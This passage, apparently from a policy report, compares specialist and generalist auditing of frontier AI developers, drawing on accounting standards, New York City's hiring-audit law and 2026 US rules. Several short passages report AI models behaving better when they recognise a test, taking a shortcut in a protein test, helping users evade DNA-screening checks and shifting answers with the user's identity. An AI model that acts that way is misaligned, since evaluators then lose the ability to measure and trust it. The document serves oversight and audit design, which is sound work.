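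Taken literally, though, the rule requires too much. METR's team was tiny compared with Anthropic's staff and couldn't have matched every role, but it found a serious weakness in the August report. It filled some of the gaps by interviewing researchers who could explain the figures, which supports Chiodo's point about people more than the point about roles. Financial auditors don't match every role either, and can audit a hospital without being able to perform surgery.

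The rule may also require too little. If Larkfield employs no virologist, an audit team that mirrors its staff won't have one either, and neither side will know which biological dangers it has missed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when developers hire outsiders to add to their own skills, they most often want this kind of specialized knowledge. An audit team should therefore be able to challenge the people whose mistakes could do serious harm, and also cover dangers that nobody at the company understands.

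### Can AI tools replace domain experts?

Shared software already lets generalists reuse some expert work. UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use. The institute has also used AI models to grade written answers with marking guides from domain experts, after comparing the models' scores with human experts' scores. Once a good set of questions and a marking guide exist, a generalist can run the test on every new model without consulting a virologist each time. A strong model can also explain unfamiliar terms, summarize the research and suggest what to test next.

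The tools work less well before anyone has written the marking guide. A generalist who asks a chatbot whether a laboratory plan would work is in much the same position as Hong's novices, who often received wrong advice and may not have been able to recognize it. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but as mistakes become rarer and subtler, a generalist is less likely to notice those that remain.

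If one AI model grades another and both learned the same false claim from the same sources, the grader will mark a wrong answer as correct. A human expert may believe the same claim, but can also test the procedure in a laboratory.

AI graders can still save experts a lot of time. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 would really help someone do harm, and an AI grader judges 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 of the 20 dangerous answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 28% of these 68 flagged answers are dangerous, so a generalist who reported the number of flags would greatly exaggerate the danger. An expert could sort them by reading 68 answers instead of 1,000. The expert should also read a sample of the other 932, since one of them is dangerous.

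If real graders are similar, an evaluator could cover more models with the same few virologists, but it would still need them, most of all for new threats and surprising results, where the existing marking guides are least useful.

### Do experts and non-experts find different faults?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing what domain experts and general testers find in the same AI model. The Frontier Model Forum states that experts can identify attacks a fixed set of tests might miss, which is plausible, but it cites no such comparison. The planted-error experiments in accounting suggest that knowing the subject helps most with finding faulty reasoning, and less with finding slips anyone could catch by checking.

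SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade DNA suppliers' safety checks. A tester has to know those checks exist to think of asking about them. But when GPT-6 Astra variants took a shortcut in a protein test, the clue was the name of a software setting, which an AI engineer with no knowledge of biology could have found and a biologist might not have looked for.

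These cases don't show how often either group would have missed the other's discovery. SecureBio's job was to test biology, so it found a biological fault. A fair experiment would give both groups the same model, time and broad instructions, and would include a third group of biologists and AI engineers working together. If Owhoso and colleagues' results carry over, that third group would do best overall but might miss some simple faults that its members would have caught separately.

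## What can a broad audit find that separate specialist tests miss?

A broad audit can find dangers in parts of a company that nobody hired a specialist to examine, and dangers that arise only when two parts work together. A tester who works across domains may also notice problems that distort every specialist's results. Nobody seems to have measured how common such problems are at AI companies, so the case for broad audits depends mainly on argument, New York City's experience with a narrow auditing law, and a little evidence from accounting.

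### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly but misjudge the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an **abstraction error**. They describe four ways this can happen, and all four could happen at Larkfield.

Auditors may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. A favorable report on Larkfield's public chatbot could be accurate but would be a poor guide to the stronger model its engineers use, or to the version one large customer uses, which has fewer safeguards.

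The product may also change after the test. Suppose biologists test the chatbot in March, when it has a strict filter on biology questions. In April, an engineer loosens the filter because students complain that it blocks their homework. The model itself hasn't changed, so nobody thinks to call the biologists back. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

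A broad audit can find dangers that arise only when parts that are safe on their own are combined. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as a series of innocent-looking steps when other software lets it use tools for hours. Testing only the model can also overstate the danger, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

Finally, a company that protects its product well may still protect its secrets badly. Larkfield might check every customer's login but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

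A security specialist could find the poorly guarded server, so this last fault might only mean that Larkfield hired too few specialists. Other faults arise from what specialists assume about matters outside their own tests. Suppose a biosecurity laboratory tests the model with its filters on and reports that it gives attackers little help. A security firm reads the report, concludes that the model isn't very dangerous, and approves moderate protection for the weights. But a thief could remove the filters. The biologists assumed that nobody would steal the model, and the security firm assumed that a stolen model would be harmless. Both did competent work, and only someone who compared their assumptions would find the mistake.

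Test results also protect nobody if managers don't act on them. Larkfield's biologists might deliver an alarming report after the model has gone on sale, or send it to a safety team that has no power to delay a release. A governance auditor could discover either problem without knowing any biology. Brundage and colleagues add that knowing how a company makes decisions helps an auditor judge its other evidence, because an internal safety report is less convincing if its writer had a reason to play down the risks.

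They also want auditors to examine computing hardware. Suppose Larkfield's chips could have done 100 units of work last year, but its records account for only 70. The rest might be idle time, bad bookkeeping, or a large model that nobody mentioned. A specialist who tests only the models Larkfield supplies would never see the gap.

These dangers are plausible, but Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how often audits miss them, and Brundage leads an institute that promotes this kind of audit. A broad auditor who discovers Larkfield's internal model but can't tell whether it is dangerous would also still need a specialist. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can drift towards whatever is easiest to examine. In a company-wide audit, that may be the policy documents.

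### Problems that affect every specialist's test

Some problems make tests less reliable in biology, hacking and every other domain. For example, a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model knew it was being tested. A biologist measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests could have the same problem without knowing it.

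Another such problem is the effect of the user's apparent identity. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) studied this using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model the email address on the user's account. The study used 280 invented or borrowed identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans.

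Claude received the same set of about 100 items for each of four tasks, whatever the user's identity. It had to predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful. None of the tasks had anything to do with the user's identity, so Claude should have treated every user alike.

| What the researchers measured | Average change for well-known AI people, compared with ordinary users |
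|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had predicted | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in a prediction | +4.0 percentage points |
| How often it reasoned about borderline requests | +10 percentage points |
| Outright refusals | Little change |

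Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an AI organization's name seems to have some effect even when the model doesn't recognize the person. The effects were much larger for a few individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5.0 points less confident in its predictions and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

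Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from several developers. Twenty-two were less confident in their predictions with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The researchers had chosen Askell because she had one of the largest effects on Claude, so her results may not be typical. When they tried all 280 identities on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th.

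Reading a model's reasoning once helped reveal this behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning traces for Askell, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, even though their behavior still shifted.

The study doesn't show that dangerous-capability scores are wrong, because Claude only estimated its chance of solving the hard problems, and its real performance may not have changed. The researchers scaled up only the tasks that showed an effect in a small pilot, and several tasks with fairly objective answers had shown none. The problem may therefore affect a test of how willingly a model helps a suspicious customer but not a multiple-choice virology test.

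A specialist would have trouble noticing such small shifts. A biology test with 200 right-or-wrong questions has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points, so a change of one or two points would look like chance. Zhong and colleagues could detect the pattern because they compared many identities on several unrelated tasks.

But Transluce found this problem without a company-wide audit, and anyone with access to Claude Code could have run the experiment. A problem that affects every domain may need an investigator who isn't tied to one domain, but who doesn't have to examine the whole company. Someone also has to make sure the biologists and hackers hear about the result and check their own tests.

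Fixing the problem may be harder than finding it. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objects that reviewing random samples of real use doesn't let testers anticipate new problems.

### What happened when New York City required a narrow audit?

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began applying it in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check those tools every year for bias by sex and race, and to publish a summary. The Center for Democracy and Technology has complained that the law is too narrow.

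The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices telling applicants about the tools. Employers without these documents hadn't necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. Two employers could use identical software, and the one that gave its score less weight might not need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so Wright and colleagues couldn't tell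 which employers were breaking the law or whether the law had reduced discrimination.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits the team could find up to November 2024. Nearly all reported results only for the groups the law lists. An employer could therefore publish a clean audit of a tool that rejected most applicants over 50 or most applicants with a disability. The paper cites earlier research linking the omission of age, disability and pregnancy to industry lobbying.

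The audits also usually examined the tool in isolation. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs. The tool advances 400 men and 340 women, so the women's rate is 0.85 times the men's. Managers then hire 20% of those men and 17% of those women, which is the same ratio. The employer hires 80 men and about 58 women, so the ratio for the whole process is about 0.72. Two specialists who each audited one stage could both approve it, even though the whole process falls below the usual threshold.

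Even within this narrow scope, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but also rejects 20 people whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced only 45 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 under this kind of worst-case assumption, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

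Some auditors tested tools on invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how the tool had treated applicants to any one of them. One software vendor still claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of bias. Desai described this danger of readers mistaking a favorable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement.

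Lawmakers and regulators made the audits narrow, so an expert in employment discrimination who did only what the law required could have left the same gaps. For that reason, the case isn't strong evidence against hiring specialists, but it is better evidence that someone has to check whether the questions put to auditors cover the harm people are worried about.

Weak enforcement also makes it hard to judge the effect of the law's scope. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit found the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city had handled complaints badly. A broader law with the same enforcement might also have failed.

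### Can specialists use their skills outside their own field?

If expertise carries over well between domains, a firm could cover more of them with the specialists it already has. Two accounting studies suggest that some of it does. NC State's *Study Finds At Least Some Auditing Expertise Applies Across Industry Sectors* describes research by Goldman, Harris and Omer, which found that audit offices specializing in particular industries also did better audits of income tax accounts in other industries. This is plausible for income tax because most companies deal with it, so an auditor can use much of the same knowledge at the next client.

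In the working draft *Can Auditor Expertise Contribute to Positive Contagion?*, Chang, Kung and colleagues (2020) studied discretionary accruals in 17,877 company-years from Taiwan. They compared auditors who had no specialty with auditors who specialized in one industry but were auditing a client in another. Discretionary accruals averaged 6.4% of assets overall and were about 0.4 percentage points lower for the specialists' clients. The gap shrank by about 0.1 points for each year the client kept its auditor, so it would disappear after roughly four years. Chang and colleagues suggest that non-specialists catch up as they get to know the client.

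The specialists may not have made the accounts more honest overall. Managers can also raise profit by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering big discounts in December. Chang and colleagues found no sign that specialists reduced this, and weak signs that their clients did more of it. Managers may have switched to a method that auditors find harder to challenge.

A more basic problem with both studies is that good auditors may become specialists because clients notice the quality of their work. Such auditors would do well in any industry without transferring anything they learned in one. Minutti-Meza's warning about differences between clients applies here too. Neither study shows that serving many industries improves an auditor, since both concern people or offices that already have a specialty.

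Skills seem to carry over less between more distant fields. Chang and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which expert chemists tackled a problem about Soviet agriculture and gave simple answers, similar to those of novices in political science. In later research, surgeons and psychiatrists diagnosed a heart problem less accurately than cardiologists did. A virologist who moves to network security is probably more like the chemists than like a banking auditor who moves to supermarkets. Their experience testing AI models would still be useful, but their knowledge of viruses wouldn't help much.

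### How much of the risk must specialists cover?

A broad evaluator will therefore probably be less accurate than a specialist in most domains. Whether it finds more faults overall depends on how much the specialists leave unexamined. Suppose a developer's faults are equally likely to lie in any of five domains. In this invented example, a specialist finds 90% of the faults in its own domain and none elsewhere, while a generalist finds 60% in every domain. Specialists in three domains would together find 3/5 × 90% = 54% of all faults, less than the generalist's 60%.

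| Domains with a specialist | Faults the specialists find | Faults the generalist finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 54% | 60% |
| 4 | 72% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 60% |

Specialists do better than a generalist only if they cover more than *b*/*d* of the risk, where *b* is the generalist's detection rate and *d* is each specialist's rate in its own domain. If *b* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.9, they have to cover more than two-thirds of the risk, or at least four of five equal domains.

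The answer depends heavily on what share of the faults the generalist finds. If the faults are subtle and the generalist finds only 30% of them, specialists need to cover just over a third of the risk, and two domains are enough. The experiments with planted errors suggest that the generalist's share would fall most for faults that an evaluator must understand the subject to recognize.

The calculation also treats all faults as equally harmful. Suppose instead that biology accounts for 60% of the expected harm and the other four domains for 10% each. Specialists in biology and one other domain would then prevent 0.7 × 90% = 63% of the harm, slightly more than the generalist's 60%. But the developer has to know in advance that biology matters most. If it hires specialists in two of the minor domains instead, they prevent only 18%. The generalist prevents 60% either way, so breadth is more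 valuable when nobody is sure which domain is most dangerous.

Faults that span domains also strengthen the case for a generalist. Suppose a quarter of all faults span domains, like the mismatch between Larkfield's biologists and its security firm, and separate specialists find none of these. Specialists in all five domains would then find 0.75 × 90% = 67.5% of faults, and specialists in four would find 54%. If a third of faults span domains, specialists in all five would find 60%, the same as the generalist. This assumes that the generalist also finds 60% of the faults that span domains, which may be too high.

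The model ignores costs and false alarms. Five specialists may cost far more than one generalist, but the generalist may raise more false alarms.

Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI evaluators. The share of faults that span domains may be the easiest to estimate. Brundage and colleagues reviewed 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, to check that their four categories of risk covered the serious cases. Researchers could ask of the same entries whether a single specialist could have found each cause beforehand. This would miss dangers that haven't yet caused an incident, including most of those inside companies.

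## Can a lead auditor directing specialists combine depth and breadth?

A lead auditor can combine depth and breadth by directing the whole audit and hiring specialists for the subjects it doesn't know. Financial auditors already work this way when they hire actuaries, property appraisers or petroleum engineers. But a lead auditor may have to rely on work it can't judge, and the final report may omit a specialist's doubts.

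### How do financial auditors use outside experts?

An oil company's accounts depend partly on how much oil it can pump from its fields, which few accountants could estimate, so its auditor might hire a petroleum engineer. In the United States, the auditor would have to follow *AS 1210*, the PCAOB's standard on using outside specialists. The PCAOB, the regulator that inspects auditors, explains in *Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* that it replaced an older version because auditors were relying on specialists more, as accounts had come to contain more estimates, and were using them in different ways. The new standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

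The auditor first looks at the engineer's qualifications, reputation and experience with the particular type of work. An engineer who knows offshore gas may be the wrong choice for shale oil. The auditor also looks for ties to the oil company, including jobs, investments, contracts and relatives. The auditor shouldn't use an engineer who lacks the necessary skill, but can use one with ties to the company if it checks that engineer's data, assumptions and methods more closely.

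The auditor and the engineer then agree on what the engineer will do, including how far the engineer is responsible for testing the data, assumptions and methods, and the auditor documents the agreement. Suppose the company reports that a field holds 100 million barrels and that it can recover 30% of them, or 30 million. The engineer checks the 30% but takes the 100 million from the company's survey. If the auditor thinks the engineer checked both numbers, nobody has checked the survey. If the field really holds 80 million barrels, the company can recover only 24 million and has overstated its reserves by a quarter.

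When the engineer's report arrives, the auditor checks that the engineer did the agreed work and that the conclusions fit the results and the other evidence. The auditor ordinarily has to do more work, or ask the engineer to, if the report contains a disclaimer that limits its use, relies on an assumption with no reasonable basis, or conflicts with what the auditor knows about the company. The auditor still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole supports the company's accounts.

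AS 1210 doesn't cover experts in income tax or information technology, because the PCAOB treats both as specialized areas of accounting and auditing. AI auditors would need a similar distinction between specialized areas of their own field and separate professions. Getting the best performance out of a model is arguably part of AI auditing, so a lead auditor should be able to supervise it closely, whereas virology is clearly a separate profession.

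Companies often use specialists to prepare their accounts, and auditors have to be more careful with these than with their own specialists. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a guide from its inspection staff, contrasts two company specialists, a petroleum engineer who reports to the company's finance chief and whose pay depends heavily on its profits, and an actuary from a respected firm with many other clients. An auditor needs more persuasive evidence before relying on the engineer. Since AI developers usually choose their own outside testers, a group like SecureBio is currently closer to the company's actuary than to an expert working for an independent auditor.

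### Do auditors understand what the experts tell them?

Auditors don't always understand an expert's work. PCAOB staff say that the work is highly technical and that the auditor may lack both full access to it and the knowledge to follow it.

Inspectors found that some auditors only filed a company specialist's report, while others failed to bring in a specialist for subjects they didn't know enough to audit. Some checked the financial data behind an estimate but ignored other data, such as geological measurements or the employee records behind a pension calculation. Accountants naturally check financial data, but wrong geological measurements can distort an estimate just as much. The lead auditor of an AI company could make the same mistake by checking the scores in a biology report without asking whether the tested model had the same filters as the one on sale.

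The staff give no figures for how common these failures are. Their examples mostly show auditors trusting experts too much or not calling them in. Inspections are less likely to reveal auditors discounting an inconvenient finding or getting an expert to reword it. If an auditor persuades an engineer over the phone to drop a warning from a draft, the audit file may contain only the final version.

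The same guide describes some better habits. Some firms involve their specialists from the first discussion of risks to the final report. Some compare a company specialist's assumptions and conclusions with related information in the accounts to find contradictions. The staff also suggest that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, ask which judgments the auditor's specialist challenged and what happened as a result. The answer may reveal a disagreement that the auditor would rather not mention. These habits are sensible, but the staff don't compare audits with and without them.

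### Who would answer for an AI audit?

Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and report. If one organization lacks some of the expertise an audit needs, they say it should hire subcontractors. They expect this to be common in the near to medium term.

A lead auditor, such as a large accounting firm, could hire a group that specializes in testing AI as a subcontractor. A "flow-down" agreement would apply the terms of the main contract to that group too. If Larkfield requires the lead auditor to protect Larkfield's secrets but lets the auditor publish unfavorable findings, the same terms would apply to the testers.

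The organizations could instead form a consortium. An accounting firm would probably find it harder to overrule biologists who are its partners than biologists it hires. But if the partners disagree, readers may not know whose conclusion to believe, so a consortium still needs someone to take responsibility for the combined result.

Developers may also contract separately with security firms. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see those firms' findings and look for gaps between ordinary security, such as preventing the theft of trade secrets, and dangers specific to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data.

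A lead auditor directing specialists ought to catch some of the faults that separate specialists miss, because one organization reads every report. The audit could also benefit from differences between reviewers. In Owhoso and colleagues' experiment, audit seniors and managers caught different planted errors. But a lead auditor who doesn't understand the reports won't notice when two of them conflict.

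### What are the weak points?

Dividing the work can leave nobody feeling responsible for the result. The biologists can say they answered the question the lead auditor gave them, and the lead auditor can say it relied on the biologists. Making the lead answerable for the whole audit removes its excuse if bad audits have consequences. So Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body, modeled on the PCAOB, that could examine audits and punish bad auditors.

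The problem is harder when the lead auditor can't judge the expert's work. Without knowing any biology, the lead can still check how many times the biologists ran a test, who chose the prompts, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the results. But the lead can't tell whether a missing step in a laboratory plan would stop a novice. A second biologist could review part of the work, which is easier if the first has documented it well enough for someone else to reproduce, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. However, suitable biologists are scarce, and two with similar training may make the same mistake.

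The lead auditor might also lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. Conflict-of-interest rules could encourage this. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclose them. They also suggest that a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical tasks for the audit where long cooling-off periods are impractical. Larkfield's former head of testing, who still owns shares, could then run the audit in practice while someone without shares signed it.

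The proposed remedy is to make lead auditors sign their findings. Brundage and colleagues report that this has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives leads a reason to check the work, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to do so. Counting hours wouldn't show whether a lead is only a figurehead, because partners who lead large financial audits also do very little of the work themselves. Asking the lead why the team rejected some other conclusion might reveal more.

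Finally, every subcontractor is another place secrets could leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarize it. But limiting access can bring back the gaps between specialists. If only the security firm knows about Larkfield's stronger internal model, the biologists won't ask to test it. The lead auditor should at least know what each specialist can't see. The questions and answers in the biologists' tests may also be dangerous to share widely, so the lead may end up relying on a test it isn't allowed to read.

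### What are accountants and AI testers already doing together?

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has a joint service with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as refunding a customer. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call the service the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The *Journal of Accountancy* reports that the service is still in pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

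The service combines SOC 2 examinations of a company's security controls with certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Desai writes that the joint service includes new technical tests every quarter.

An earlier partnership, which covers AIUC-1 without the SOC 2 examination, shows more clearly who does what. Schellman (2026) explains that AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes detailed reports. The tests use thousands of scenarios based on real incidents and designed to make the agent misbehave. Sensiba, another accounting firm, describes the auditor's job as reviewing the deployed agent's code, settings and logs. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it was fully accredited to do this.

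Quarterly tests are frequent for accounting, but agents can change quickly. If a company changes its agent at a random moment, the next test is about six weeks away on average.

It is also unclear who would answer for the whole assessment. An accounting firm signs a SOC 2 report, but under the Schellman partnership AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate. If the joint service works the same way, customers could receive two documents from two organizations, with nobody responsible for what they mean together. AIUC also has several roles of its own, because it developed the standard, tests agents against it and sells insurance for them. Insurance may give AIUC a reason to be strict, if it loses money when a certified agent causes harm, but it also has a reason to certify as many agents as it can. (Two of Brundage's co-authors work at AIUC, including its co-founder Rajiv Dattani.)

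The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets companies display their AIUC-1 certification in its public security registry. KPMG had one of its agents certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. If KPMG later audits clients against AIUC-1, it will be applying a standard it helped shape, owned by the company that certified KPMG's agent.

All these partnerships involve AIUC, so they amount to one experiment. They also cover only part of what a frontier AI audit would need. They combine people who check controls with people who test agents, but because they deal mainly with business risks, they have no obvious role for specialists such as virologists.

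### How could a biologist's doubt get lost?

Suppose Larkfield claims that its new model gives novices no significant help in making a dangerous virus. Larkfield hires a lead auditor that is good at testing AI and reviewing governance but employs no biologists, so the lead hires a biosecurity laboratory.

The lead might settle the audit's scope before hearing the biologist's doubts. Larkfield suggests checking whether the model scores below experts on a written virology test. The biologist would object that such a test is weak evidence of practical ability, but if the lead has already signed the contract, changing the question will take time and money. The lead should therefore consult the biologist before agreeing to the scope. The contract should also let the auditors change the scope if they find something unexpected, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

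The lead then checks the biologist's experience and learns that the biologist advised Larkfield two years ago. Few others could do the work, so the lead keeps the biologist but pays a second one, with no ties to Larkfield, to review the methods. They agree that the first biologist will choose harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, the lead's engineers will get the best performance out of the model, and the lead will confirm that the tested model is the one Larkfield plans to sell.

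The model writes 20 laboratory plans, and none would work as written. The biologist is still worried, partly because two of the plans each contain only a small mistake that a persistent novice might correct. Twenty plans is also a small sample. If a share *r* of the model's plans would work, the chance of finding none in 20 is (1 − *r*)²⁰, which is about 5% when *r* is 14%. The test therefore can't confidently rule out that one in seven of the model's plans would work.

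The warning now has to pass through four more documents.

| Document | What it contains about the test |
|---|---|
| Biologist's draft | None of the 20 plans would work as written. A novice might be able to correct two of them, and the sample can't rule out that one plan in seven would work. |
| Laboratory's final report | None of the 20 plans would work. Two contained minor errors. The sample was small. |
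| Lead auditor's notes | No workable plans in 20 attempts (small sample). |
| Full audit report | Testing found no workable plans. |
| Public summary | The auditor agrees with Larkfield that the biological risk is low. |

Nobody has lied, and each version resembles the one before it. The most damaging change may be "minor errors", which sounds unimportant to someone who doesn't know that a plan with a small mistake is more dangerous than one with a large one. If a warning has an 80% chance of surviving each of the four steps, it has a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% chance of reaching the public.

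A rule like the one in AS 1210 would help at the second step, because the lead would have to treat the small sample as a reason for more work. Suppose the lead asks for 200 more plans and the biologist finds that four of them, or 2%, would work. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain no workable plans about two-thirds of the time, so the first result was not very reassuring.

Larkfield's engineers then comment on the draft audit report, arguing that the four plans are harmless because they leave out a difficult step. The lead can't tell whether this is true and may be tempted to compromise on milder wording. It should send the argument to the biologist, who replies that any trained technician would fill in the missing step. The lead should keep both the argument and the reply in the audit record.

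Before publication, the biologist reads the full report and the public summary, then either confirms in writing that both represent the findings fairly or adds a dissent. If this check catches a lost warning 90% of the time, the chance that the warning reaches the public rises from 41% to 94%. Larkfield can ask the lead to remove details that would help someone make a virus, but not the biologist's conclusion.

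The lead then signs an opinion on the whole audit, and the biologist signs the part on biology. In the opinion, the lead states that Larkfield followed its release procedure but that the evidence doesn't support its claim about novices. The lead also names the model version the biologist tested, so that readers know to ask for a new test when Larkfield changes the model.

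## What expertise do laws, agreements and accreditation schemes require of AI auditors?

Current rules are generally more specific about an auditor's independence than about its knowledge. The White House accord sets no qualifications. Illinois will require auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice is the most demanding, because it requires evaluators to know both the risk they are testing for and how to test AI models. All of these rules allow several specialists to share the work.

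### What did the six companies promise?

President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check these controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether they are "operating as intended". A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports.

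A control can operate as intended and still be weak. Suppose Larkfield's engineers give every new model a virology quiz as one of the company's controls. An accountant could confirm that the engineers never skipped the quiz and that a high score would have delayed the release. A biologist might notice that the quiz is too easy to show anything, but the accord doesn't clearly require anyone to check whether it is hard enough.

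According to Stan, the companies agreed in December that each must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing the audit. Under this schedule, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will check, and before it knows what expertise the audit needs.

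In December, the White House also described the job differently from the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds like testing models, which METR and SecureBio do, while the accord's wording is closer to checking controls, which Schellman does.

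### Has anyone answered the criticism that the accord doesn't define an auditor?

Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objects that two developers could both keep the promise even if one's assessment were much less rigorous than the other's. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, rules on conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. Her firm would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but she is right that the promise leaves this gap.

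Neither the administration nor the signatories seem to have replied to her publicly. The December commitments came four weeks after her article and added deadlines, but apparently no qualifications for auditors. Trump's general position, Mascellino reports, is that the accord is morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories could still fill the gap, because they agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, but then the audited companies would decide who may audit them. The government could also fill it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, should know how a regulator supervises auditors, because he once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees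 the PCAOB.

Leaving the definition open at first may make sense, because nobody has measured whether accountants or AI testers find more faults at AI companies, and an early definition might exclude the better group. But leaving it open only helps if the companies publish enough about their auditors for others to compare the results, and the accord doesn't appear to require that.

### What will Illinois require?

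California, New York and Illinois all require large AI developers to publish safety information, but only Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Audits begin in 2028 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, and up to $3 million for later ones.

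The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence". This includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired a few AI safety researchers for an earlier project might qualify.

The audit clause doesn't mention biology, although the bill covers the risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. It covers each of these risks only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

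One reason for the omission is that the auditor mainly checks compliance. A developer has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that a biosecurity laboratory will test every new model. The auditor would check that the laboratory did the tests and that managers considered the results before release. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether the tests were any good, and the bill sets no qualifications for the laboratory.

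The bill therefore assumes that a generalist auditor and specialist testers will both be involved, but it regulates the auditor much more closely. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. This requirement may be hard to apply, because Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use.

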